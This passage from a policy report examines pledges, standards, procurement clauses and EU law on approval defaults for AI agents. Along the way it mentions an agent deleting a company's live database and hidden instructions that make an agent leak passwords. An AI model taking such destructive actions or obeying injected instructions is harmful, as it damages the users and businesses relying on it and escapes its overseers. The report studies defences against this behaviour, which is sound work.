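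Far fewer companies published results. At the six-month point, Cable, then a senior adviser at CISA, counted "maybe 15 or so" reports that showed concrete, measurable progress, though no company's deadline had passed by then. An undated copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from only ten companies. That page may be incomplete, since it omits Okta and Sophos, which Bright Defense says had described their progress by the six-month point.

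Some signatories of CISA's secure-by-design pledge made substantial changes. Snowflake announced that it would block logins that rely on a password alone, Amazon Web Services required more of its customers to use a second login step, and Fortinet began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. These companies changed how their products behave for everyone, as a pledge on approval defaults would ask vendors to do. In "These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge," published by *The Record*, signatories said they had made significant security improvements since joining. But they were describing their own work, and may have planned some of it before they joined.

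The pledge did not require outside verification, and CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence" to it. Cable told The Record that the agency planned to bring in a civil-society organisation to judge progress because it did not want to be "both the convener and the arbiter". Cybersecurity Dive did not mention such an evaluator when it reported the departure of the campaign's leaders in April 2025.

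CISA also chose not to remove companies that fell behind. Cable argued that the public should be able to see who had signed and then published nothing. That works only if CISA's list of reports is complete, because otherwise readers can't tell a company that published nothing from one whose report CISA hasn't linked. The policy also lets a company keep the benefit of having signed, whatever it does afterwards.

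Fewer companies would probably sign a stricter pledge. Companies resisted firmer commitments before the launch. In March 2025 BSA, a software trade group, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming Secure by Design. A person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that companies would "clap back" if CISA promoted the pledge again. The pledge's future is also uncertain. According to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*, CISA gave itself 60 days from 26 October 2026 to review its current services.

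### What a pledge on agents would need

A pledge on agents would work better with a fixed requirement than with a goal of "measurable progress". Yearly progress reports suit slow work such as removing a class of coding errors, but a vendor could loosen its approval default a month after publishing a good report on it.

Here is an illustration of such a commitment, which no agency or vendor has published:

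> Every agent product we sell, on every plan, will start in a mode that holds high-impact actions until a person approves them. We will announce any change to that starting mode 30 days before it takes effect, and our name will come off the list if the new mode no longer meets this commitment.

Outsiders could check this commitment by running the fresh-installation test described earlier, without waiting for a company's report. It resembles CISA's goals on vulnerability records and disclosure policies, which Cable said the agency could track from public data. But for default passwords, CISA had to rely mainly on what companies published about themselves.

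The main difficulty is how strict to make the commitment. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google could probably sign a strict version with little difficulty, but Anthropic and Cursor would have to stop leaving high-impact actions to a second model by default. If the pledge allowed "a person or an automated check", all five companies could sign immediately, but the only effect would be to make it more embarrassing to loosen controls later. That would still be useful if the main concern is that vendors will eventually remove controls without replacing them.

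A buyer can learn little about an agent's approval settings from whether its vendor signed a general security pledge. An earlier list of 267 signatories includes GitHub, Microsoft, Salesforce and Snowflake, all of which offer agent products. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on that list, though they may be among the roughly 100 companies that signed later.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

A technical standard can be more exact than a pledge because it distinguishes what a company must do from what it should do. The most relevant published standard began as a voluntary British code, the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The government published the code in January 2025 and said it would submit it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard. The code's full text, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, covers software vendors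 that offer AI services to customers, which would include companies selling agents. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* notes that a business that chooses to comply must follow all of the code's required provisions.

The resulting European standard is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, a distinction that matters for approval.

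The clearest requirement is that, where an AI system works with other systems, developers and operators shall ensure that its permissions there "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". An agent repairing an online shop doesn't need the power to delete the live database, so an operator following this rule would not give it a key that allows this. The rule would also have prevented the PocketOS agent from using a key that could delete everything in the account, provided that someone had noticed the key. But the rule only limits what an agent can do, and doesn't settle whether it must ask before doing something it has permission to do.

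ETSI is less firm on human oversight. Developers or operators "should incorporate and maintain capabilities to enable human oversight", and a vendor could satisfy this by offering an approval mode that is off by default. But "where human oversight is a risk control", they shall "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" that reduce the risk through that oversight. A vendor that relies on approval prompts would arguably have to check that people read them. A vendor that replaces the person with a second model would not have this duty, but it would still have to make its product withstand attacks and unexpected inputs.

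Two other provisions bear on changes to a default:

- Developers and operators shall address the security risks of any new or updated setting. Anthropic's move to auto mode is the kind of change that would call for such an assessment, but the standard does not require the vendor to publish it.
- Operators shall tell end users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly. A freelancer may have no operator, unless the vendor counts as one.

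ETSI also has an implementation guide with examples, and the UK government commissioned the guide's first version. Adding an example approval default to the guide would probably be easier than amending the standard, but vendors wouldn't have to follow the example. Neither CISA's pledge nor the ETSI standard calls for vendors to agree on a common approval default.

### Other standards work on agents

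In the United States, a standard is most likely to come from NIST. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked companies and researchers for evidence on how to secure AI agents, with a deadline of 9 March 2026, and will use the answers for voluntary guidelines. CAISI asked about ways to limit and monitor an agent's access, and about harm that agents cause without an attacker, including by pursuing a goal through an unwanted shortcut, so the guidelines could cover accidents as well as attacks. The topics in CAISI's announcement don't include which mode a product should start in.

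The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body under the standards consortium OASIS Open, could also write a norm. It has more than 40 industry partners, including Google and Microsoft. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) describes CodeGuard as a set of rules that help coding agents write safer code, for instance by keeping passwords out of it. The announcement applies the phrase "secure-by-default" to the code that agents produce, not to their approval settings. CodeGuard works with Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, which suggests that one project can reach several rival products. A shared approval default would be harder to agree on, because it would change how those products compete.

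### Certification and public comparison

A certifier could start from the ETSI standard, since ETSI has published a companion document on how to assess conformity with it. But a product that never prompted a person for approval could still meet every provision, because no provision sets a starting mode, so the certifier would need to add one that does.

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but it does not require this, and a change to a default may look minor. This report therefore infers that a certificate for an approval default should lapse as soon as the vendor loosens the default, even if the rest of the product stays the same. Otherwise, a vendor could earn the certificate with a strict default, then remove the default and keep the certificate.

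A public comparison avoids some of these problems because it does not require vendors to agree. A tester could run the fresh-installation test on each product and publish the results side by side. The pledge gives testers some help, since signatories promise a disclosure policy that lets the public test their products and protects people who act in good faith. That protection may not cover complaints about a default, which a vendor could call a design choice rather than a vulnerability.

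A comparison could measure the wrong thing. Counting prompts would favor a product that asks about all 22 file reads. If the score depended only on whether the database survived, it would favor a product with a cautious model, which the vendor may replace next month. The tester should report separately whether a person had to approve each high-impact action and how well any automated check performed. Buyers who trust automated checks could then give the second result more weight.

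### Competition law

Competition authorities could scrutinize an agreement among rival vendors about approval defaults. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some whose benefits consumers share. Users choose agent products partly by how often they interrupt, so vendors that agreed on minimum approval requirements would be agreeing not to compete on part of what customers want.

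A good purpose does not by itself make an industry agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is unreasonable. An approval default is a much narrower restriction. Vendors could still compete on price, sandbox quality and looser modes that users can select, so a court would probably treat it more leniently than a ban on bidding.

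An agreement among vendors is safer if an independent body writes the minimum, users and security researchers take part, and each vendor decides separately whether to follow it. CISA's pledge has some of these features, since the agency published the terms and companies signed individually. But CISA also held monthly meetings where signatories could speak candidly on condition of anonymity. Such meetings are useful for comparing ways to report vulnerabilities, but riskier if rivals use them to tell each other when they plan to change a default.

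Under the minimum approval default, the controls come at no extra charge. That term should stay out of any agreement among vendors, because competitors who agree to charge nothing are still agreeing on a price. CISA can recommend free security features, as it already does, without asking vendors to agree on it among themselves.

### Vendors and projects that stay outside

A norm is harder to keep when a popular rival ignores it. In the game with vendors bearing 20% of losses, a strict vendor with a loose rival earns 40 and would earn 46 by loosening too. If loosening lost it a tenth of its customers, it would earn 41.4, which is still more than 40. Staying strict would earn more only if loosening lost it more than about 13% of its customers. A penalty that is big enough when every vendor follows the norm can therefore be too small when one large vendor doesn't.

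An open-source project may have no company behind it to sign a voluntary commitment. ETSI counts individuals who create AI systems as developers, but acknowledges that some of its provisions fit systems with open-source models less well. Even if a project's maintainers adopt a strict default, anyone can copy the code and publish a version with a looser one.

That matters less if only people who want a looser mode seek out the copy, since a minimum default is meant to allow that choice. It matters more when the original is popular and starts in a loose mode, as Singapore's IMDA said of OpenClaw. A pledge or certificate can't cover such a project unless its maintainers want to take part, but a tester could run the same test on OpenClaw and publish the result beside those of the commercial products.

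## Procurement requirements

A vendor may face few consequences for breaking a voluntary pledge, but it loses revenue if a large customer leaves. In the 2023 guide, CISA and its partners urged customers to use this purchasing power. They want IT departments to assess software before buying it, using criteria that emphasise secure-by-default practices, and executives to support those criteria. If the organisation accepts a product's risks anyway, a senior executive should approve the decision. The agencies also suggest that IT leaders in different organisations coordinate their requests, so that manufacturers know which security work to do first.

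### How one buyer's rule can change the default for everyone

A purchasing rule binds only the buyer and the seller, but it changes the default for other customers when the vendor finds it cheaper to change the product for everyone than to maintain two versions. Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), a consultancy's advice to companies that sell cloud services to the US government, recommends that a provider run one secure commercial cloud and bring new features to federal agencies just as it does to private customers.

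Suppose that in the two-vendor game, vendors bear 20% of the losses from loose defaults, and government buyers make up a tenth of the market and refuse to buy a loose product. As in the certification example, a vendor that loosens its only product loses a tenth of its customers and earns 49.7 instead of 50. If it sells the government a strict edition and everyone else a loose one, it earns 54.7 minus the cost of the extra edition. The government's rule therefore protects other customers only if the extra edition costs more than about 4.7.

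Separate government editions exist. BeyondTrust's *FedRAMP* (2026) is a configuration guide for one such security product, "Identity Security Insights for Government". Hosting and documenting a separate cloud service takes more work than changing an approval default, which may be a single value in a settings file. Anthropic already sets a stricter starting mode for Claude Code customers with the HIPAA configuration, and it could do the same for a government without changing the starting mode for freelancers.

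Contracts also don't cover software that the purchasing department didn't buy. An employee can install a free coding agent on a work laptop and start using it in whatever mode the vendor chose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* advises organisations to prevent staff from sharing sensitive information with unapproved AI tools, including consumer services. Employers have to enforce this through their own policies and device controls. A strict contract could even make the problem worse if staff turn to free agents because they find the approved one slower.

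### The "Secure by Demand" questions

When CISA and the FBI released a guide for software buyers on 6 August 2024, they explained that acquisition staff often understand the basic security requirements of a purchase but don't assess whether the supplier made security a core consideration from the start (CISA, 2024). CISA's *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024) adds that buyers tend to check how well a supplier protects its own company, but also need to know how well its product resists attackers. An agent vendor could protect its own company very well and still sell an agent that starts with no controls.

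CISA and the FBI suggest that buyers ask questions before the purchase, put security requirements in the contract where appropriate, and keep assessing the product afterwards. The last step is especially important for agents, because an update can change the starting mode after the buyer has signed.

Their questions about default settings cover logins. Buyers should ask whether the manufacturer turns on multifactor authentication by default at no cost, and whether it has eliminated default passwords. None of the questions covers what a product may do without asking, so a buyer could add one: "In which mode does a new installation start, and which actions can the agent then take without a person's approval?"

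The two agencies' advice on logs fits agents better. They want manufacturers to include in a product's baseline version security logs that cover configuration changes, and cloud providers to keep those logs for at least six months at no extra charge. An agent log that also recorded who or what made each change could have helped the Cursor user whose approval setting kept reverting.

### Australia's rules for agencies and sellers

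Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the government on technology, including how to buy it. In June 2026, it published the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Government agencies that explore, develop or use agents are "expected to apply" the addendum, which sets no starting mode for vendors' products.

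The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements* require agencies to keep either a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop". The Digital Transformation Agency describes the second as letting systems run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. An agency could therefore meet the requirement with an agent that never asks for approval, as long as someone is watching and can step in before irreversible or high-risk actions. Stepping in soon enough would be hard in practice, given that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

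The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements* on design recommend, but do not require, that agencies maintain approvals for high-impact tools and ensure that agents can't bypass them. The mandatory items include fail-safes, such as automatic rollback, and technical requirements for kill switches. Rollback would help after a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but not after a leak.

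A contract can bind the vendor, which the addendum can't do. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* explains that the government's model clauses for AI make the seller responsible for ensuring human oversight of the system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* also has clauses on oversight, logging, and a "circuit breaker" for intervening in or disengaging the system. The agency offers the template as guidance for AI that the seller provides as a cloud service, not for on-premise software, so it suits an agent that runs on the vendor's machines better than one that runs on a developer's laptop.

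An optional clause in the template requires the seller to notify the buyer of changes that affect the security described in an independent assessment. Loosening the agent's default approval setting would require notice only if the assessment had covered that setting, and the clause does not require the seller to give notice before the change.

Another DTA clause makes terms unenforceable if the seller tries to impose them by having a user click "I agree". Vendors might therefore struggle to rely on a warning like Claude Code's, in which the user accepts responsibility for whatever an unsupervised agent does.

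The Australian Signals Directorate's publication on cyber defence includes two lists of questions for security chiefs to put to vendors when buying AI tools. The questions cover who is accountable when the AI makes an error, how the system behaves when it is unsure, and what controls can restrict or disable it. The answer about controls should show whether an administrator can lock the approval mode, but neither list includes a question about which mode the product ships in.

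The same publication tells organisations to deploy AI tools "securely by default, with conservative configurations and minimal privileges" and to require human approval for high-impact or "state-changing" actions. This leaves the buyer to configure the product. The agency also tells customers to buy only products that are secure by design, but its questions for buyers don't help them judge an agent's starting mode.

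### FedRAMP

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for use by US federal agencies. Its *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires providers to write instructions for configuring their services securely and make them available, though not necessarily to the public. The instructions must explain the settings that only top-level administrators control. *RFC-0015 Recommended Secure Configuration Standard*, also from FedRAMP, traces this requirement to an executive order.

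FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that providers set new administrator and other privileged accounts to the providers' own recommended secure defaults. This would do little for approval defaults, because the account of an ordinary developer running an agent may not count as privileged, and each provider chooses what to recommend. A vendor that recommends auto mode can ship it as the default and still follow FedRAMP's advice. A provider that ignores FedRAMP's recommendation can still comply, but its configuration guide is then what CISA calls a hardening guide.

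FedRAMP also suggests that providers let customers compare their current settings with the recommended ones, export all security settings in a machine-readable format, and see how the recommended defaults have changed over time. These features would give buyers useful evidence.

FedRAMP has also stopped requiring providers to give 30 days' notice before every significant change, and now requires it only for "transformative" ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Providers decide which category a change belongs to (FedRAMP, *Significant Change Notification*, 2026), so a vendor could argue that a new starting mode is a smaller change. The vendor's quarterly reports would still have to include any updated security recommendations, but a customer might not read about the new mode until weeks after it took effect.

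### Federal contract clauses and the software attestation

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, has proposed a standard clause for AI. The draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts for AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reported that this March draft covered how vendors manage changes to their systems and would override the vendors' commercial terms. A requirement that vendors give notice before loosening a default would have fitted naturally with the provisions on system changes.

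Industry objected, and in June GSA proposed a revised clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as governing data safeguards, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists the clause's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

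The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In 2025 it issued memoranda on using AI, acquiring it and applying "unbiased AI principles", and in April 2026 it issued another on buying more commercial products. None of them is about AI agents or default settings. Buying commercial products could help a rule on defaults reach the public, because agencies would be buying the same products as everyone else.

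Until January 2026, OMB also required agencies to collect a form in which software producers attested that they followed secure development practices. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the requirement and called the process "unproven and burdensome". The form is now optional, and each agency sets its own policy for checking software. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal acquisition rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

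The form concerned how companies develop software, so its loss did not directly weaken any rule on approval modes. But OMB lost a government-wide process to which it could have added a question about them. Each agency can now write its own terms, and if those terms differ, vendors have more reason to configure each agency's copy separately than to change the product. OMB's complaint that the old process rewarded compliance over real security is a good reason to ask vendors for test results instead of signed statements.

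### A model clause on approval defaults

The following clause is an illustration. No government or company has adopted it.

> *Example contract terms for approval defaults in agent products*
>
> (1) In every edition that the Supplier sells or gives away, a new installation will hold each action listed in Schedule A until a person approves that action and its target, even if the user accepts every preselected choice during setup. An automated check does not count as a person's approval. Users and administrators may change the setting afterwards. (2) The Supplier will give the Buyer's named contact at least 30 days' written notice of any change, including one made from the Supplier's servers, that lets a Schedule A action run without this approval. The change will not affect the Buyer's installations until the Buyer agrees. (3) The Buyer's administrators can lock the approval mode at no extra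 charge. If the product cannot confirm what the lock requires, it will refuse Schedule A actions. (4) The Supplier will give the Buyer the results of a fresh-installation test before delivery and after every change to the starting mode, and will let the Buyer repeat the test. The product will log each change of mode and who or what made it.

Schedule A would list the high-impact actions from the minimum approval default, such as deleting remote data. The buyer could also require conformity with the ETSI standard, but that would not determine which mode the agent starts in. For the fourth paragraph, a vendor could borrow from FedRAMP's newer certification route. Aprio describes that route as replacing a one-time document review with continuous, automated evidence of a system's current state.

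### A vendor that complies in form only

Suppose an invented vendor wants the contract but would like to keep its agent as free of interruptions as possible.

| What the vendor does | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Ships the strict mode, but preselects a looser one on the setup screen | Breach of paragraph 1 |
| Has a second model approve the actions | Breach of paragraph 1 |
| Gives the buyer a strict edition and the public a loose one | Breach of paragraph 1 |
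| Loosens the mode from its servers and mentions it only in the release notes | Breach of paragraph 2 |
| Lets the agent run without the lock when its servers are unreachable | Breach of paragraph 3 |
| Asks about all 40 actions in the shop task | Complies |
| Shows the raw command with no explanation of the risk | Complies |
| Keeps inviting users to switch to a looser mode | Complies, though a lock would stop them from accepting |

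The last three rows are harder to fix with contract language. A product that prompts for every action will wear its users out, and many will then turn approval off, as the contract allows. Before accepting the product, the buyer could run a two-week trial with staff doing ordinary work, and record how many prompts they see and how many they refuse. The buyer could also attach a sample prompt to the contract that states the target and the risk in plain language. Both steps take time and knowledge that a small buyer may not have.

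Schedule A will also go out of date. If the vendor later lets the agent make payments, a list written for coding work won't cover them. A general phrase such as "any action that is hard to reverse" would cover them, but the two sides could argue about each case. A yearly review of the list is probably the better compromise.

Penalties are another weak point. GSA's revised AI clause requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government can end a contract for cause, Crowell & Moring report. Under a similar term, the vendor could loosen the approval mode, wait for a complaint and then restore it without penalty. The buyer would need a refund for the period of the breach, or the right to end the contract after a second breach.

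### Speed, reach and the agencies' own preferences

The best argument for procurement is that one agency can add the clause to its next contract without waiting for a legislature. OMB's memorandum leaves US agencies free to do so. But rules for a whole government take longer, as GSA's clause shows, and can be withdrawn quickly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), OMB ended its standard process with a four-paragraph memorandum, and the replacement will probably create more uncertainty for vendors.

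The more serious limit is how far the clause protects people outside the agency. Only the words "every edition" in paragraph 1 protect a freelancer, and vendors would fight hardest to remove them, because Anthropic and Cursor would have to change their public defaults or give up the sale. An agency with competent administrators gets nearly all of its own protection from the other paragraphs and from setting the mode itself, so its negotiators have little reason to insist on those words for people who aren't their customers. In the game, buyers with a tenth of the market could keep a vendor strict, but a single agency is unlikely to have that large a share. Coordinated requests, as CISA and its partners recommend, would help only if the agencies agreed on the same wording.

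If the vendor refuses to cover every edition, the buyer could instead require it to publish a list of differences between the public default and the one in the contract. Freelancers would at least learn that a government had asked for something stricter.

One well-staffed agency could share its expertise by writing Schedule A and running the tests, and schools or town councils could copy the results. Vendors would also have fewer different clauses to answer.

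Agencies may also not want more approval prompts. Lucy Poole of the DTA said in the agency's June announcement that it hopes to balance cutting friction with services "to near zero" against appropriate safeguards. She was talking about public services, but an agent that waits for an official's approval makes a service slower. FedRAMP wrote in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that it wants agencies to get the latest capabilities "without undue delay". At least one US official doubts that agencies have the staff to keep a person involved at every step.

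An agency that wants fewer approval prompts could still buy a product with strict defaults and loosen them for particular work. Under the 2023 guide's advice on accepted risks, a senior executive would have to approve that choice in writing. If the product comes with permissive defaults, the agency gets fewer prompts without anyone there having to decide on it.

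## Regulation and liability

Unlike a contract, which protects the customer who negotiated it, a law can bind every vendor in a market, including those that sign no pledge and sell nothing to governments. None of the laws discussed here mentions approval modes. European Union law comes closest, because from December 2027 it will require most software sold in the EU to ship with a secure default configuration.

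### The Cyber Resilience Act's secure default

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software used with a connection to a device or network. Manufacturers must sell each product "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset it to its original state. The Act thus makes secure defaults, the core of what CISA and its partners recommended in 2023, a legal requirement.

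The Act does not define a secure default configuration. It does require manufacturers to enable automatic security updates by default where applicable, with an easy way to opt out. For most other settings, the right default depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

Another item on the list requires manufacturers to protect "commands, programs and configuration against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". A hidden instruction that makes an agent send out the shop's passwords could count as manipulation of a command, though a vendor might reply that nobody altered the command because the model wrote it that way from the start. The requirement could also cover a change to the user's approval mode without real consent, such as the one Cursor users reported.

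Manufacturers must also minimise "the negative impact by the products themselves" on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This requirement was probably written for hijacked devices that flood a network with traffic, but its wording doesn't require an attacker. An agent that deletes the shop's live database by mistake takes down a service on another machine. The Act defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and incidents include accidents. EU law may therefore cover a case like PocketOS, which CISA's 2023 definition leaves out.

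The Act requires a result and lets the manufacturer choose the controls. An agent that started with no approval prompts, no sandbox and no automated check would almost certainly fail to comply. Codex, which starts in a sandbox with network access off, would have a good case for compliance. Whether Claude Code's auto mode complies would depend on how well its second model performs against realistic attacks and mistakes.

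A vendor could not defend a loose default by saying that users prefer it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, manufacturers must judge risk against a regulatory threshold, not their own commercial strategy, costs or tolerance for risk. If they can't reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

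The Act lets a manufacturer and a business user agree to depart from the secure default only for a "tailor-made" product, such as an agent that a bank commissions for its own payment system. Sorena, a compliance software vendor, reads this exception narrowly. A bank that buys an ordinary subscription would probably not qualify, and neither would a freelancer.

### Installed and hosted agents

Whether the Act covers software depends largely on where the software runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own systems, including browser extensions. It doesn't normally apply to software that runs elsewhere and that users reach only through a browser.

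| Agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a laptop, with the same vendor's model running remotely | Yes, including the remote part | The agent can't work without the vendor's servers |
| Code editor that uses another company's model | The editor, yes; the model service, probably not | Another company designed the model service |
| Assistant installed as a phone app | Yes | The user installs and runs it |
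| Agent used only through a web browser | Usually not | The user never receives the software |
| Open-source agent that nobody makes money from | Usually not | Nobody supplies it commercially |

Cursor sets its approval default in the editor, so the Act would cover the setting even when an Anthropic model proposes the actions. The second row therefore matters less than it may seem.

The fourth row shows a gap in the rules. A shopping or email assistant in a browser can spend money and send messages just as an installed one can, but its starting mode would usually fall outside the Act. Cloud companies above a certain size come under NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security. It mainly covers how a company manages risks to the systems it runs, so it is a poor basis for a rule on what the company's agent may do in a customer's inbox.

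A vendor that supplies a free plan as part of its business is still a manufacturer under the Act. Open-source agents are harder to classify. According to Orrick, free open-source software can fall within the Act if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, so a company that gives away an agent to sell access to its model is probably covered. An agent like OpenClaw would be exempt only if nobody made money from it in this way.

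Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance also treats variants with different configurations as distinct products. A vendor that sells a strict edition to governments and a loose one to everyone else would therefore need a secure default for the public edition too.

### When the duty starts, and what a breach costs

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The secure-default duty applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

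For software, this exemption could last a long time. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a company that first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028. If version 1.0.1 is only a minor update, a copy sold weeks later still counts as placed on the market on 1 January. By the same reasoning, an agent installed in 2028 may still be exempt if it first appeared in 2026.

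Loosening the approval default could end the exemption. Under the Act, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or its level of risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, stresses the change's effect on risk, such as new attack scenarios, over its size. A one-line change that lets an agent contact unfamiliar servers without asking could therefore qualify. However, a vendor that had planned for looser modes in its original risk assessment could argue that it had foreseen the risk. Orrick adds that modifying an older product doesn't oblige the vendor to make the whole product comply.

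The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible. This supports one part of the minimum approval default, that nobody should have to accept a looser approval mode to get a security fix.

The maximum fine for breaching the security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the two-vendor game, a vendor that bears 20% of the losses and has revenue of 60 gains 5.2 if it alone loosens its approval settings. A fine of 2.5% would cost it 1.5, so loosening would still be profitable. For a company that sells only agents, a single maximum fine would cancel the gain only if its turnover were below about €173 million, because €15 million would then exceed the gain. The percentage matters more to a company like Microsoft or Google, because it applies to turnover from all its businesses.

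National authorities can combine fines with orders to correct a product or restrict its sale, which could cost a vendor far more. Consumer groups will also be able to sue over breaches that harm consumers collectively. But most vendors will assess their own compliance at first. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, only products on the Act's lists of "important" and "critical" categories face stricter assessment rules, and a coding agent doesn't obviously belong to any of those categories.

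### Standards and guidance that could mention agents

The July 2026 guidance is not binding. Orrick describes it as adopted, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, formal adoption must wait for all the language versions. The contents list of the March draft has no section on AI agents. The draft's worked examples of remote processing are a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a mobile network.

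The European Commission is also preparing guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's AI Act fit together. It is tentatively planned for the end of 2026, according to the minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), held in June. The listed topics include security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting, so the guidance could cover approval defaults, but nothing in the minutes indicates that it will.

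Technical standards may matter more. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The two core standards, on secure development and handling vulnerabilities, were due by 31 October 2026, and others should follow by October 2027. The Commission is drafting a second request for standards on products outside the "important" and "critical" lists. A standard on agents would fit naturally in that request, because most agents probably fall outside those lists.

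The *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), from the EU's cyber security agency ENISA, explains the principles to small manufacturers. It divides secure by default into "default hardening" (starting in a restrictive state) and "guided protection" (helping users stay safe through warnings and recovery tools). The playbook is not legal guidance, and following it doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act.

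If the standards leave approval out, an individual EU country can't make it a condition of sale, because the Act prevents member states from adding their own cyber security requirements for selling products it covers. France could require a strict approval default in the agents its government buys, but not in every agent sold in France. A minimum for the whole market would have to be set at EU level, most easily through a standard or through "common specifications", technical requirements that the Commission can issue as another way to comply.

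### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses human approval more directly, but for fewer products. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to override or stop the system and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

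The *EU AI Act FAQ* quotes the Commission as saying that the Act's definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" and adds that agents have no category of their own. An agent that repairs an online shop is not high-risk merely because it acts without asking for approval. If an employer uses the same agent to rank job applicants, the stricter rules for high-risk systems could apply, and the employer may take on some of the provider's duties by putting a general-purpose product to a high-risk use.

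The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amending legislation also delayed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system, so a provider could meet much of it with an approval mode that is off by default. It goes further for AI that identifies people remotely from their biometric data. Generally, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This statutory approval rule for a high-impact decision works because the law names one decision and one moment for checking it, whereas an agent's high-impact actions take many forms.

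### Data protection by default

Since 2018, Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data each purpose needs. By default, they also must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention".

Article 25 of the GDPR requires that, by default, personal data not be made accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". The individual is the person the data describes, so if an agent published a shop's customer records, a developer clicking "approve" would not count as the customers' intervention. Sending the records to a single attacker would not fit this phrase, though it could breach other parts of the regulation, including the duty to keep data secure.

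Regulators do enforce the rule on default settings. In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the accounts of child users were public by default. TikTok was responsible as the "controller" because it decided how to process the children's data. In the shop example, the shop is normally the controller, so it would be responsible even though the agent's vendor chose the starting mode. The GDPR only encourages software makers to take data protection into account.

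The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises controllers to assess off-the-shelf software and switch off functions that lack a legal basis or don't fit their purposes. That is sensible advice for a large company with a privacy team, but for a small shop it recreates the problem CISA and its partners described, in which the customer has to find and correct the vendor's settings.

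*Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, published by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office in January 2026, warns that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly, and that agents might process more personal information than their instructions require. It also stresses that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy. The report explores emerging risks and is not formal guidance. Its concerns support limiting what an agent can read more than asking permission afterwards, since most approval modes let agents read files without a prompt.

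### Britain's ban on universal default passwords

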